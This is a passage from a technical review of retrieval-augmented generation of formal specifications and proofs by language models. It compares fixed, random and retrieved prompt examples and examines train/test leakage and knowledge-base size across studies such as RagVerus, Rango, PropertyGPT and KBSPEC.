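| With signature and tests | 95 (53%) | 18 (10%) | 12 (7%) | 1 (1%) |
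| With five retrieved examples | 114 (64%) | 103 (58%) | 52 (29%) | 35 (20%) |

With retrieved examples, the share of problems for which GPT-4 produced a strong, verified specification rose from 19% to 58%. Its pass rate hardly improved, largely because empty and weak specifications had inflated the baseline. Of the 104 methods that verified without examples, 48 had no postconditions.

It is harder to tell how much of this improvement is due to retrieval, because the third prompt also adds a step-by-step method and a separate drafting stage. Misu and colleagues also did not test five fixed or random examples in the same format. Every stored example has postconditions, so any five might have taught GPT-4 to include some. A longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-4 did worse when the prompt included the signature and tests.

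The examples helped more when the model had fewer attempts. With one attempt per problem, they raised GPT-4's pass rate from 33% to 48%, a gain of 16 percentage points. With five attempts, the gain was 6 points. Sampling more answers can partly make up for missing examples, at least by this lenient measure.

Fixed examples also help. In the Java study by Le-Cong and colleagues, fixed examples and notes on syntax together nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3's pass rate. Wahid and colleagues noticed in 2026 that without examples in the prompt, the model might write 15 properties for a Solidity contract in one run and 5 in the next. With a few examples, or with the task split into a chain of prompts, the difference fell to one or two properties. This was an informal observation, and the number of properties may be steady even if the properties are poor.

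### Retrieved against fixed examples

A better way to test the search is to give the model examples in every condition and vary only how the system chooses them. Zhong and Si (2025) did this in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, using RagVerus, a system for the Rust verifier Verus. The functions in their tests already have preconditions and postconditions. The model, GPT-4o from August 2024, has to add the loop invariants and other annotations that Verus needs to complete the proof. The results are therefore direct evidence about loop invariants but not about postconditions.

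The baseline prompt contains the same general examples for every task. RagVerus replaces them with up to three retrieved examples and keeps the instructions the same length. A task counts as solved only if the proof passes and the model has left the code and the specification unchanged. Without the second condition, a model could succeed by deleting a difficult postcondition.

The first test used 139 short tasks from VerusBench, an existing benchmark, with five samples per task. Zhong and Si compared two indexes for retrieving examples. The code index holds embeddings of the code, and the text index holds embeddings of plain-English summaries that a language model wrote.

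| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Fixed examples | Code index | Text index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, simple programming problems | 78 | 17 | 54 | 45 |
| Diffy, programs with arrays | 38 | 2 | 19 | 23 |
| Verus tutorials | 23 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| All | 139 | 25 (18%) | 84 (60%) | 76 (55%) |

The success rate more than tripled with the code index. The text index did better only on Diffy, where many programs have the same sequence of loops but compute different things. In one pair, the code looks alike but the invariants differ because one program deals with remainders and the other with a sum. A summary can include that difference, but a lead of four tasks out of 38 is too small to prove much.

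These figures probably overstate the benefit of retrieval, because Zhong and Si removed only the task being solved from the knowledge base and left in the other VerusBench tasks with their finished proofs. The baseline was also much weaker than the best available method. AutoVerus, an earlier system that merges and repairs many candidate proofs, had already solved 137 of the benchmark's 150 tasks. On tasks this easy, retrieval mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. The developers of AutoVerus had tested the same fixed-example baseline with up to 125 model calls per task, and it solved 45%, compared with the 60% that RagVerus solved with five.

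The second test used 755 functions from four large Verus projects. Both conditions now allowed two samples and up to two rounds of repair. Besides examples, RagVerus retrieved type definitions and helper function signatures, which lengthened the prompt by up to 1,000 tokens.

| Project | Tasks | Solved with fixed examples | Solved with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines | 383 | 59 | 75 |
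| Vest, a set of parsers for binary data | 214 | 25 | 39 |
| IronKV, a distributed database | 129 | 21 | 27 |
| Anvil, software for managing clusters of computers | 29 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 755 | 111 (15%) | 153 (20%) |

The total rose by 38%. The abstract's figure of 27% matches the increase for VeriSMo alone, where the count rose from 59 to 75. Even with retrieval, GPT-4o failed on four out of five tasks.

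Zhong and Si call a task simple if its proof calls no other proof function, and complex if it does. In VeriSMo, the whole gain from retrieval came from the 52 simple tasks, where the number solved rose from 7 to 23. Of the 331 complex tasks, the system solved 52 both with and without retrieval. Zhong and Si conclude that this kind of retrieval does little for hard proofs, and point out that some complex tasks need more helper functions than the system returns, or proofs of more than 80 lines. Retrieval seems to have helped more with complex tasks in the other three projects, where subtracting the simple tasks from the totals gives a rise from 42 to 67 solved out of 342.

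The choice of knowledge base may explain the difference. The final paper describes a search for examples across all four projects, but its VeriSMo results are identical to those in the first version of the work, *RAGVERUS* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where the search covered VeriSMo alone. Since the model samples its answers at random, the two papers probably report the same runs, so VeriSMo's complex tasks may never have had examples from other projects. The wider search seems to matter, because when Zhong and Si restricted it to IronKV for the IronKV tasks, the number solved fell from 27 to 16.

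### Random examples

Zhong and Si also tried random retrieval on the 129 IronKV tasks. It solved 18, compared with 21 for the fixed examples and 27 for normal retrieval. The three-task gap between random and fixed examples could easily be chance. The nine-task gap between random and normal retrieval is less likely to be chance, but one run on one project isn't enough to be sure. If random examples really do worse than fixed ones, using a poor retriever can be worse than using fixed examples.

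An earlier study of a related task, *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), had far more data. It used Codex, an OpenAI model for code, to write English comments for Java methods from two large collections, Funcom and TLC. The model version was code-davinci-002, from 2022. The main measure was BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. One method for choosing similar examples counted the words that two pieces of code have in common.

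| Examples in the prompt | BLEU on Funcom | BLEU on TLC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| One random | 23.1 | 21.1 |
| Ten random | 33.4 | 27.2 |
| One similar | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Ten similar | 64.5 | 60.7 |

One similar example gave better output than ten random ones on both collections. Geng and colleagues repeated every setting a hundred times, so luck in sampling does not explain the difference. Choosing examples by comparing embeddings instead of shared words gave much the same result.

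BLEU, the measure they used, is a weaker guide to specifications because it rewards the reuse of familiar phrases, while wording does not affect a verifier's result. Their category closest to specifications is comments that state what must hold before or after a method runs. In that category, one similar example scored about the same as ten random ones on Funcom (35.7 against 36.2) but better on TLC (33.2 against 28.7).

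With ten similar examples, the model scored 79.6 in this category on Funcom, and 86.3 when the examples were selected using embeddings. Scores that high mean that the output repeats the human comment almost word for word. A programmer can phrase a condition in many ways, so the model is unlikely to produce the same words just by understanding the code. More probably, the collection contained nearly identical comments on nearly identical methods.

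### Removing retrieval from Rango

Rango, the Coq prover, allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because Thompson and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of its language model for each condition. The copy that works without examples therefore never learned to depend on them. The model is a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even when it appeared in 2023. In the standard project-wise training, the test theorems come from projects left out of the fine-tuning data.

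They ran the comparison on two samples of 500 theorems:

| Version of Rango | Proved in sample A | Proved in sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 160 | 150 |
| Without lemmas | 159 | 145 |
| Without similar proofs | 111 | 102 |
| Without any retrieval | 89 | 93 |

The paper's best-known figures come from sample B, where Rango proved 47% more theorems than the version without similar proofs (150 against 102) and 61% more than the version without retrieval (150 against 93). The corresponding figures for sample A are 44% and 80%. The difference between 61% and 80% comes from a small number of theorems, because the version without retrieval proved so few. Retrieval added 57 theorems in sample B and 71 in sample A, or about 11 and 14 percentage points. This gain shrinks if the fine-tuning data includes other files from the same project.

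Similar proofs account for most of the gain. Removing only the lemma statements reduced the number of theorems proved by one in sample A and five in sample B. The lemmas helped more when the prompt contained no proofs, adding 22 theorems in sample A and 9 in sample B. This is probably because a retrieved proof already names the lemmas it uses, so a separate list adds little.

### What the model takes from an example

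The clearest gain is in syntax. In the Dafny study, GPT-4 failed to verify 73 methods from a description alone, and 51 of these contained grammatical errors that stopped the verifier from reading them. With retrieved examples, 16 of its 61 failures had such errors. For PaLM-2, all 176 failures had them without examples, compared with 43 of 124 with examples.

Other errors became more common as the grammar improved. GPT-4's failures from violated loop invariants rose from 4 to 23, and those from postconditions that the verifier couldn't prove rose from 3 to 13, though these methods had at least reached a proof attempt. PaLM-2's most common problem became unknown names and types, with 66 cases out of 124. It often called library functions that don't exist in Dafny, and five examples, though they can show correct grammar, can't list everything the language lacks.

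Without retrieved examples, GPT-4o often wrote annotations for the Verus projects that were logically sound but used Rust's ordinary 32-bit integers where the verifier requires the special integer type that Verus reserves for proofs. VeriSMo also defines its own integer types. Any example from the project shows which type to use, which may be why retrieval helped so much on VeriSMo's simple tasks, which need the right types but no other proof functions.

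Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely the output on VeriSMo resembled the human-written version. Retrieved examples raised the BLEU score from 48 to 56 in the runs with repair. The code with no annotations scores 47, so the annotations the model wrote without retrieval brought the text hardly any closer to the original. With retrieval, the model picked up the project's style, but the number of complex proof tasks it solved did not change.

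Models can get some of what examples provide from other sources. Wahid and colleagues found that the test contracts their model wrote often lacked necessary import statements, so they required a fixed output format. PropertyGPT's prompt likewise includes its own syntax sample, so the retrieved properties mainly show the model what kind of guarantee to look for. Running PropertyGPT without the retrieved properties would therefore be a good test of whether models learn guarantees from examples.

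The Dafny study offers some evidence that retrieved examples improve the output. With them, every method that GPT-4 wrote had a postcondition, though this could be simple imitation of the format. But among verified methods that had postconditions, the share with strong ones also rose, from 34 of 56 (61%) to 103 of 114 (90%). The step-by-step instructions may explain part of the improvement, since they had the model determine what the method should guarantee before it wrote any code.

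A case from Geng and colleagues suggests that a model can learn a pattern from an example without copying its content. The method `playPrevious` goes back one item in a playlist. Codex described it as playing the next song or video when given random examples, but correctly wrote that it plays the previous video when given similar ones. The most similar stored method had the comment "Play the first item" and the word "first" in its name. Codex may have learned from this to look for the adjective in the method's name. One case can't establish that, but it fits the result better than copying does, because the example didn't contain the word "previous".

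If examples mainly convey form, their answers might not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on classification and multiple-choice tasks by replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, and they concluded that the examples mostly show the format, the possible answers and the sort of text to expect. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the effect of wrong answers varies widely between tasks and set-ups. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the examples and found that large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones largely ignored them.

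The first result probably applies to the grammar of a specification language, which a model can learn from a wrong specification as well as from a correct one. It is less likely to apply to the content, because a classifier chooses among a few familiar labels, while a specification is long and can be wrong in many ways. If stronger models follow their examples more closely, a bad specification in the knowledge base could also do more harm as models improve. None of the specification studies in this section tested this by deliberately adding wrong specifications.

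The model may also simply copy. In the earlier CompCert example, the last line of Rango's proof differs from that of a retrieved proof only in the lemma's name:

```
retrieved:  eapply val_inject_incr; eauto.
written:    eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.
```

In Coq, copying tactics from existing proofs can prove many theorems. Tactician, an older tool without a language model, finds the stored proof states most like the current one, tries the tactics people used there, and discards those that Coq rejects. Thompson and colleagues ran it on all 10,396 theorems of their benchmark, with the same ten-minute limit as Rango but without a graphics processor. Tactician proved 24.8% and Rango 32.0%. Rango without retrieval proved only about 18% of the two smaller samples, so reusing stored tactics seems to work better than a small fine-tuned model without examples.

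Together, the two tools proved 3,866 theorems. Given their separate totals, Rango must have proved 2,034 of Tactician's 2,575 theorems and another 1,291 that Tactician missed. The language model therefore adds a good deal to copying, although it misses 541 theorems that copying can prove. Rango's lead was smaller on two projects that began after the model's pretraining cutoff, where it proved 30.1% of the theorems and Tactician proved 28.3%.

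Copying should be harder with specifications than with proofs, because a postcondition names particular variables, while a tactic such as "split into cases" works in many proofs. A fair baseline would take the nearest stored specification, substitute the new program's names by a mechanical rule, and run the verifier. It might do almost as well as a language model on a standard token's `transfer` function, but renaming variables could not turn the specification of `min` into one for `max`. Neither the Dafny study nor the PropertyGPT paper includes such a baseline.

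## Which examples must be held out for a fair test?

A fair test gives the system a knowledge base like the one its users would have. When Zhong and Si tested retrieval on a short Verus task, they left the finished proofs of the other tasks in the knowledge base. If one of those tasks closely resembles the test task, the model may only need to make small edits to an existing proof. Otherwise, it has to apply an old idea to different code. Engineers face both situations, because some extend a partly specified project and others start a new one.

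### Where to draw the line

Suppose the collection includes a token project, and one of the test items is a rule about the token's `transfer` function. The experimenter can divide the collection in several ways:

| Split by | What the system can still retrieve | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Other rules about the same `transfer` | Adding to a function that already has some specifications |
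| Function | Rules about the token's other functions | Finishing a partly specified file |
| File | Rules from the project's other files | Adding a component to a verified project |
| Project | Rules from other projects | Starting on a new project |
| Date | Rules that existed before the test code | Using the system when the code was new |
| Benchmark | Rules from a separately built collection | Moving to code of a different origin |

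A split by property is especially lenient when the system retrieves examples by comparing code, as PropertyGPT does. Suppose experts wrote one rule about the caller's balance after a transfer and another about the recipient's. If the first is in the knowledge base and the second is in the test, the system compares `transfer` with itself and finds a perfect match. The model then has to change little more than a name and a sign. Someone completing the specification of `transfer` would have the first rule to work from, but someone with a new token would have neither.

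Splitting by function removes the exact match but leaves related functions such as `transferFrom`, which moves tokens in much the same way. Splitting by file removes many of these too, but the project's types and conventions remain available. On VeriSMo's simple tasks, those conventions may have been most of what GPT-4o needed.

A random split by project can still leak information from the future, because the knowledge base may include a specification written years after the test code. In *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested models that write comments and name methods. They compared a mixed-project split, which shuffles all examples together, with a cross-project split and a time-based split, in which the models train only on examples from before a given date. The three splits led to conflicting results about the models, so a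 ranking of two retrieval systems under one split may not hold under another.

A test can also hold out examples by the idea they use instead of where they come from. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for machine-written proofs in the proof assistant Lean, has a split in which every test proof uses at least one premise (a lemma or definition) that no training proof uses. Its retrieval-based prover proved about 51% of the test theorems under a random split and 26% under this one. Without retrieval, the figures were about 48% and 23%. The harder split roughly halved the success rate, but retrieval added about three percentage points under both splits. An equivalent test for specifications would remove every access-control property from the knowledge base and then use contracts that need one.

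Systems that also train a model need separate decisions about which examples to hold out of training and which to hold out of retrieval. Thompson and colleagues fine-tuned Rango on other projects but let it retrieve from the project under test. Their main result therefore shows how well a tool with no fine-tuning on a project can help someone who is partway through it, but not how the tool would do on the project's first theorem, when there is nothing to retrieve.

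### PropertyGPT's test on 90 properties

Liu and colleagues chose nine of their 23 projects at random and aimed to test ten expert properties from each. Aave Proof of Reserve has only three, so they took seven more from Aave V3, which belongs to the same organisation. They gave PropertyGPT the functions that these properties concern, so it did not have to identify which functions were worth specifying.

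In the table below, "left over" means a project's properties that were not among the 90. A candidate matches if the human judges found it equivalent to one of the tested properties.

| Project | Tested | Left over | Candidates written | Candidates that match | Tested properties found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave Proof of Reserve | 3 | 0 | 38 | 25 (66%) | 3 (100%) |
| Aave V3 | 17 | 42 | 61 | 32 (52%) | 15 (88%) |
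| Celo Governance | 10 | 25 | 39 | 29 (74%) | 10 (100%) |
| Furucombo | 10 | 10 | 23 | 11 (48%) | 7 (70%) |
| OpenZeppelin | 10 | 70 | 2 | 2 (100%) | 1 (10%) |
| Opyn Gamma | 10 | 23 | 30 | 14 (47%) | 8 (80%) |
| OUSD | 10 | 6 | 100 | 67 (67%) | 10 (100%) |
| Radicle Drips | 10 | 26 | 17 | 9 (53%) | 7 (70%) |
| Sushi BentoBox | 10 | 12 | 70 | 49 (70%) | 10 (100%) |
| All | 90 | 214 | 380 | 238 (63%) | 71 (79%) |

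The published figures of 80% recall and 64% precision are averages over the nine projects, so they differ slightly from the pooled figures in the last row. The 238 matching candidates cover only 71 expert properties because many of them restate a property that another candidate already covers. For OUSD, a token meant to hold the value of a dollar, 67 candidates match ten properties.

Recall tends to be higher in projects where PropertyGPT wrote more candidate properties. It wrote at least 38 candidates in each of the four projects where it found every tested property, and between 17 and 30 in the three projects where recall was 70% or 80%. More candidates mean more chances to find a tested property, but they also suggest that retrieval found more code above the similarity threshold, since each match leads to one candidate.

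OpenZeppelin, the library that other projects import instead of rewriting, is the extreme case. The paper's text reports two OpenZeppelin properties as reproduced, but in its results table both candidates match the same property.

Without this project, average recall would rise from 80% to 89%, but average precision would fall to 60%, because the project's two candidates were both correct and gave it perfect precision. Properties from the same project also tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample is closer to nine observations than to 90. Based on the spread between projects, the standard error of the 80% recall is about 10 percentage points.

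### Did the test projects supply examples?

The meaning of the 80% depends on how the properties in the "left over" column were used. Liu and colleagues write that they split off 90 properties and "used the rest as reference properties". Taken literally, this is a split by property, which leaves 533 of the 623 properties in the knowledge base. Of those, 214 (40%) come from the nine projects under test. Removing those projects entirely would have left only 319.

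These totals are uncertain. The counts for the 23 projects in the paper's appendix add up to 664, not 623. The difference of 41 equals the count for one project, Compound's MoneyMarket, so the total of 623 probably omits it. If the knowledge base did include that project, the two sizes would be 574 and 360.

The OpenZeppelin result suggests that the split was by project. Under a split by property, 70 of OpenZeppelin's 80 properties would have been available for retrieval, more than for any other project in the test. Some would concern unrelated functions, but ten properties drawn at random from the 80 should usually have close matches among the other 70. Yet PropertyGPT wrote only two candidates. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of reference properties, which also makes little sense if OpenZeppelin's own properties were available.

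A third possibility is that the knowledge base contained all 533 properties, but the retriever skipped those from the project under test. That would fit both the wording and the OpenZeppelin result, but the paper doesn't describe such a filter.

The released data do not settle this question. Liu and colleagues' repository has a folder for each of the 23 projects and a combined file named `combined_output_train_all.csv`. The file's name suggests a single collection, but the list of files does not show which entries PropertyGPT could search during this test. A record of the property retrieved for each of the 380 candidates would answer the question.

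Aave Proof of Reserve avoids the problem, because all three of its properties were in the test and none could have served as an example. PropertyGPT found all three. But Aave accounts for ten of the 23 projects, including successive versions of the same lending protocol. Even if Liu and colleagues removed all nine test projects from the knowledge base, the other eight Aave projects would supply 156 of its 319 remaining properties. Splitting by project therefore does not ensure that the test code comes from a developer whose other projects are absent from the knowledge base.

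Test data can also influence a system through its settings. Liu and colleagues fitted PropertyGPT's ranking weights on code from the same Certora collection and don't mention leaving out the nine test projects. They also chose to keep the top two candidates after comparing the options on those nine projects. The effect is probably small, since the ranking does little to separate good candidates from bad ones. A more flexible ranking model fitted this way could memorise much more of the test data.

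### Copies under another name

Removing a project does not remove copies of its code from other projects. Allamanis (2019), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, compared models' scores on collections with and without near-duplicates and found that duplication sometimes inflated the reported scores by up to 100%. A retrieval system is even more exposed to this inflation than those trained models, because its purpose is to find the stored item closest to the query.

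Searching for identical text catches only the simplest copies. Here are the working lines of two `transfer` functions:

```
balance[caller] -= amount;   balance[recipient] += amount;
funds[sender]   -= value;    funds[to]          += value;
```

They have no names in common, so a check based on shared identifiers would give them a similarity of zero. If the experimenter replaces the names with placeholders in order of appearance, both become

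```
a[b] -= c;   a[d] += c;
```

and the copy is obvious. The two functions also need the same specification, apart from the names.

Thompson and colleagues dropped any training file containing a theorem whose statement exactly matched one in the test or validation set. This sensibly guards against copy and paste, but a theorem with one renamed variable would pass the check.

Deleting every near-copy is not always right either, because many real tokens are near-copies of other tokens, and a tool that retrieves the matching specification for one is working as intended. Reporting results separately for near-copies and everything else is more informative. Without that separation, results such as the BLEU score near 80 in Geng and colleagues' comment-writing test are hard to interpret.

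KBSPEC, the system for Java, builds part of its knowledge base by practising on mutated versions of its test programs. Wang and Sun tested it on 699 programs from FormalBench, the benchmark of Le-Cong and colleagues. The knowledge base starts with documentation and repair guidelines, and KBSPEC adds the specifications and repairs that lead to a successful verification during practice. The practice programs come from FormalBench-Diverse, a set of 6,219 mutated programs.

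Wang and Sun used 1,794 of these variants, an average of two to three per test program. In each of up to ten practice rounds, KBSPEC worked on 100 of them chosen at random. A variant with renamed variables, or with a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop, computes the same thing as the original, so its postcondition also fits the original once the names match. Storing a solution to the variant is therefore close to storing an answer to the test.

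The learned entries also dominate at test time, making up more than 98% of what KBSPEC retrieves with each of the three language models. KBSPEC rejects a new entry if its similarity to a stored entry is above 0.95, but this only prevents duplicates within the knowledge base. It does not exclude entries that are similar to the test programs.

It is unknown how many of the 699 test programs benefited, but with GPT-5.2 at most about a third can have a variant of themselves in the final knowledge base. About 80% of its entries are learned, which makes about 240 if it keeps to its limit of 300. The real share is probably lower, because some entries will concern the same program. Other entries may still help in an ordinary way, for instance by showing how to avoid a construct that the verifier doesn't support.

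KBSPEC's pass rate with GPT-5.2 was 74%, compared with 42% for SpecGen, an earlier system that does not learn from the variants. The 32-percentage-point gap therefore reflects both a better method and access to closely related programs. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the practice and test programs are similar, and they also tried the finished knowledge base on a second benchmark.

A stricter test on FormalBench would be easy to run. It would divide the original programs into two halves, build KBSPEC's knowledge base only from variants of programs in the first half, and test on the second. Repeating the test with the halves swapped would cover all 699 programs. If the pass rate stayed near 74%, variants of the test programs in the knowledge base could not explain much of the gain.

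### What the model already knows

A language model may have seen the test code or its specification during pretraining or fine-tuning, and no change to the knowledge base can undo this. This exposure helps the model even without retrieval, so it can make retrieval look less useful than it is. Leakage through the knowledge base, by contrast, raises the score only when retrieval is on, which makes retrieval look more useful than it is.

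An experiment by Thompson and colleagues shows the second effect. Besides their usual split by project, they divided the whole dataset by file, so that the fine-tuning data included other files from the test projects. They trained a new copy of each version and tested both copies on the same 500 theorems:

| Version of Rango | Proved after a split by project | Proved after a split by file | Increase |
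|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 160 | 184 | 15% |
| Without lemmas | 159 | 177 | 11% |
| Without similar proofs | 111 | 140 | 26% |
| Without any retrieval | 89 | 127 | 43% |

Every version improved, and the one without retrieval improved most. It had learned some of the projects' lemmas and proof patterns from the training files, whereas the complete version could already look many of them up. Retrieval therefore added 57 theorems instead of 71, a relative gain of 45% instead of 80%. The split by file alone would make retrieval look much less useful than it is on a project the model has not trained on.

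The table also shows that Rango proved 160 theorems with retrieval but no training on the project, and 127 with training on the project but no retrieval. Retrieval has an advantage in this comparison because it can use proofs from earlier in the same file, which a split by file keeps out of the training data. But a random split by file can also favor training by putting later files into the training data, including some that apply the theorem being tested.

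Experimenters at least know what is in the fine-tuning data. Thompson and colleagues could therefore exclude nine of their twelve benchmark projects from a comparison with Graph2Tac, another prover for Coq, because Graph2Tac had been trained on those nine. The comparison covers 496 theorems from the other three.

Pretraining data is harder to check. The benchmark projects were on GitHub before the training cutoff of Rango's underlying model, so their proofs may be in its training data. Rango did almost as well on the two projects that began after the cutoff as on the main benchmark, but the theorems in those projects may be easier or harder than the benchmark's.

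Comparing Rango with other provers roughly controls for difficulty. Rango's lead over Tactician, which has no pretrained language model, fell from 29% on the main benchmark to 6% on the new projects. This drop would be consistent with Rango having benefited from old proofs in its pretraining data. But its lead over Proverbot9001, which also has no pretrained language model, hardly changed, from 66% to 62%. If pretraining had inflated Rango's original score, both leads should have fallen noticeably. Tactician may suit the new projects unusually well, but two projects are too few to tell.

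PropertyGPT has no such control. The Certora reports in its collection are older than the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Liu and colleagues used, so OpenAI could have included them in its training data. Splitting the examples by property or by project would not reveal this. The missing run without retrieval would help here too, because memorised properties should also appear in its output.

### A worked test for one project

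Aave V3 makes a good example because it has so many relatives in the collection. Certora's report on it dates from January 2022 and contains 59 properties, of which Liu and colleagues tested 17. The appendix gives a date and a count for every project, so one can work out what each split would leave. These figures start from the full 664 properties:

| What the experimenter removes | Properties left | Of these, from Aave |
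|---|---|---|
| The 17 tested properties | 647 | 201 |
| All of Aave V3 | 605 | 159 |
| All ten Aave projects | 446 | 0 |
| Everything dated January 2022 or later | 248 | 17 |

The test could then proceed as follows.

1. Choose the row that fits the intended use. An auditor who began work on Aave V3 just before the report appeared could have had at most the 248 properties in the last row. Aave's own engineers, returning to the project later, would be closer to the first.
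2. Replace names with placeholders and compare each test function with the code behind every remaining property. Mark the near-copies, so that the results can be given with and without them.
3. Set the similarity threshold, the ranking weights and the number of candidates to keep on other projects, and leave them alone afterwards.
4. To compare the rows, draw several random samples of 248 properties from each of the three larger collections. Otherwise a stricter split also means a smaller knowledge base, and a lower score could come from either.
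5. Run the same model with retrieved examples, with fixed examples and with none, and have judges who don't know the condition compare the output with the expert properties.
6. Publish the retrieved property behind every candidate.

If recall fell sharply between the first and second rows with knowledge bases of equal size, PropertyGPT would be relying on Aave V3's own properties. A drop between the second and third rows would point to reliance on the rest of Aave's code. With 17 tested properties, one more hit changes recall by six percentage points, so the procedure would have to cover many projects before small differences were meaningful.

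## Does a larger knowledge base give better specifications?

A larger knowledge base is more likely to contain code similar to the new function. This is the main reason to expect better specifications from a larger collection, but it doesn't establish how quickly the best match improves as the collection grows, or whether a closer match leads to a better specification. No published study of specification generation seems to have varied $N$, the number of stored entries, while keeping everything else fixed. The direct measurements of the effect of size come from question answering and from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps.

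### How fast the best match improves

Picture every stored function as a point, with similar functions close together. Around the new function, draw a ball of radius $r$. In $d$ dimensions its volume is $c\,r^d$, where $c$ depends only on $d$. If there are $\rho$ stored entries per unit of volume, the Poisson formula in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) gives the chance that the ball is empty:

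$$P(\text{no entry within } r) = e^{-\rho c r^d}$$

Setting this to one half gives the median distance to the nearest entry:

$$r = \left(\frac{\ln 2}{\rho\, c}\right)^{1/d}$$

If the collection grows and its mix stays the same, $\rho$ rises in proportion to $N$, and so

$$\text{typical distance} \propto N^{-1/d}$$

The dimension $d$ is the number of directions in which the items vary, which may be far fewer than the coordinates in an embedding. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) defines $d$ by how the average distance between nearest neighbours changes with the size of the collection. On a log-log plot of distance against size, the line has slope $-1/d$.

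| $d$ | Effect of ten times the items | Items needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% shorter | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 21% shorter | about 1,000 times as many |
| 20 | 11% shorter | about a million times as many |

For $d = 10$, increasing the number of items tenfold multiplies the distance by $10^{-1/10} \approx 0.79$. Halving the distance takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many items, so PropertyGPT's knowledge base would have to grow from 623 properties to about 640,000.

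We can convert these figures to cosine similarity because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1 - \cos)$. If the best match has a similarity of 0.80, ten times as many entries would raise it to about 0.87, and a thousand times as many to 0.95. Each doubling shortens the distance by 7%, whether the collection grows from 50 entries to 100 or from 50,000 to 100,000, so adding one entry helps a small collection much more.

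The calculation assumes that the new function comes from the same distribution as the stored ones, that the items are independent, and that they are spread fairly evenly around the new function. Real code breaks all three assumptions. A copied token contract may have a near-perfect match in a collection of fifty, while a library like OpenZeppelin may have none, however large the collection is.

### Entries from new projects

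The independence assumption fails most clearly within a project. PropertyGPT compares only code, so a second property about the same `transfer` function adds an entry at the same point as the first. The second property may show the model something else to specify about `transfer`, but it doesn't bring the collection closer to any other function. Properties about different functions in one project are less redundant, though they often share types, conventions and purpose.

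A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that one project in 50 contains a certain kind of function, for instance one that pays out an insurance claim. The chance that none of 23 projects has one is

$$0.98^{23} \approx 0.63$$

If a collection lacks such a function, doubling the number of properties by specifying the same 23 projects more thoroughly will not add it. Adding the same number of properties from 23 new projects lowers the chance that the function is missing to 39%. For PropertyGPT, 23 overstates the number of independent sources, because ten of its projects are Aave's and the collection therefore represents at most 14 developers. With 14 independent draws, the chance that the function is missing would be 75%.

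In Zhong and Si's test on IronKV, searching four projects solved more tasks than searching IronKV alone, which also suggests that a larger knowledge base helps. But the IronKV-only collection was both smaller and less varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to size.

### Larger pools in question answering

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), a different group from PropertyGPT's developers, varied $N$ directly in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* They tested GPT-3, a 2020 model, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short factual answers. They drew pools of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 70,000 solved questions from the training set and always put 64 examples from the pool in the prompt.

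The share of exactly correct answers rose with the size of the pool when the 64 nearest questions were chosen by embedding, with both embedding models tested. Accuracy barely changed with pool size when the 64 were chosen at random, which rules out the possibility that larger pools simply contained better questions. With the full training set of about 79,000 questions, the better embedding model reached 41.6%, compared with 28.6% for random choice.

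Some of this improvement probably came from retrieving the answer itself. When Liu, Shen and colleagues skipped GPT-3 and copied the answer to the nearest stored question, that answer was right 24% of the time. For a test question about which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the retrieved examples included almost the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". A larger pool is more likely to contain such a near-duplicate. For specifications, the equivalent is a near-copy of the new function, and an improvement that comes from near-copies is little evidence that a larger pool helps with code that has none.

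Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, used a much larger store, which held 1.4 trillion tokens of ordinary text instead of solved examples. The prompt included the three best passages of 256 words each. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the store on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and showed no clear sign of levelling off. It also rose on MMLU, a broad exam that requires more reasoning. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, only the weakest of the main models gained much.

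They also compared the whole store with parts of it. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, as percentages of correct answers:

| Store | Tokens | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.1 | 26.6 | 45.8 | 36.6 |
| Code from GitHub | 53 billion | 64.2 | 26.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
| Books | 26 billion | 70.5 | 28.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | a few billion | 72.6 | 34.6 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
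| Everything | 1.4 trillion | 77.0 | 34.6 | 49.3 | 39.4 |

On Natural Questions, Wikipedia alone did as well as a store hundreds of times larger, because annotators took the reference answers from Wikipedia in 2018. The source of the text mattered more than the amount in these comparisons. The 53 billion tokens of code in the larger store didn't help with these questions, but irrelevant text did little harm, since the retriever mostly picked passages from the relevant fields. On TriviaQA, whose answers are scattered more widely, the full store was clearly better than any of its parts.

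A retrieved passage can contain the answer to a factual question, whereas a stored specification usually has to be adapted. The smaller gains on MMLU and MedQA may therefore better indicate how much a larger knowledge base would improve specifications, although Shao and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable textbooks and medical papers in their store also limited those gains.

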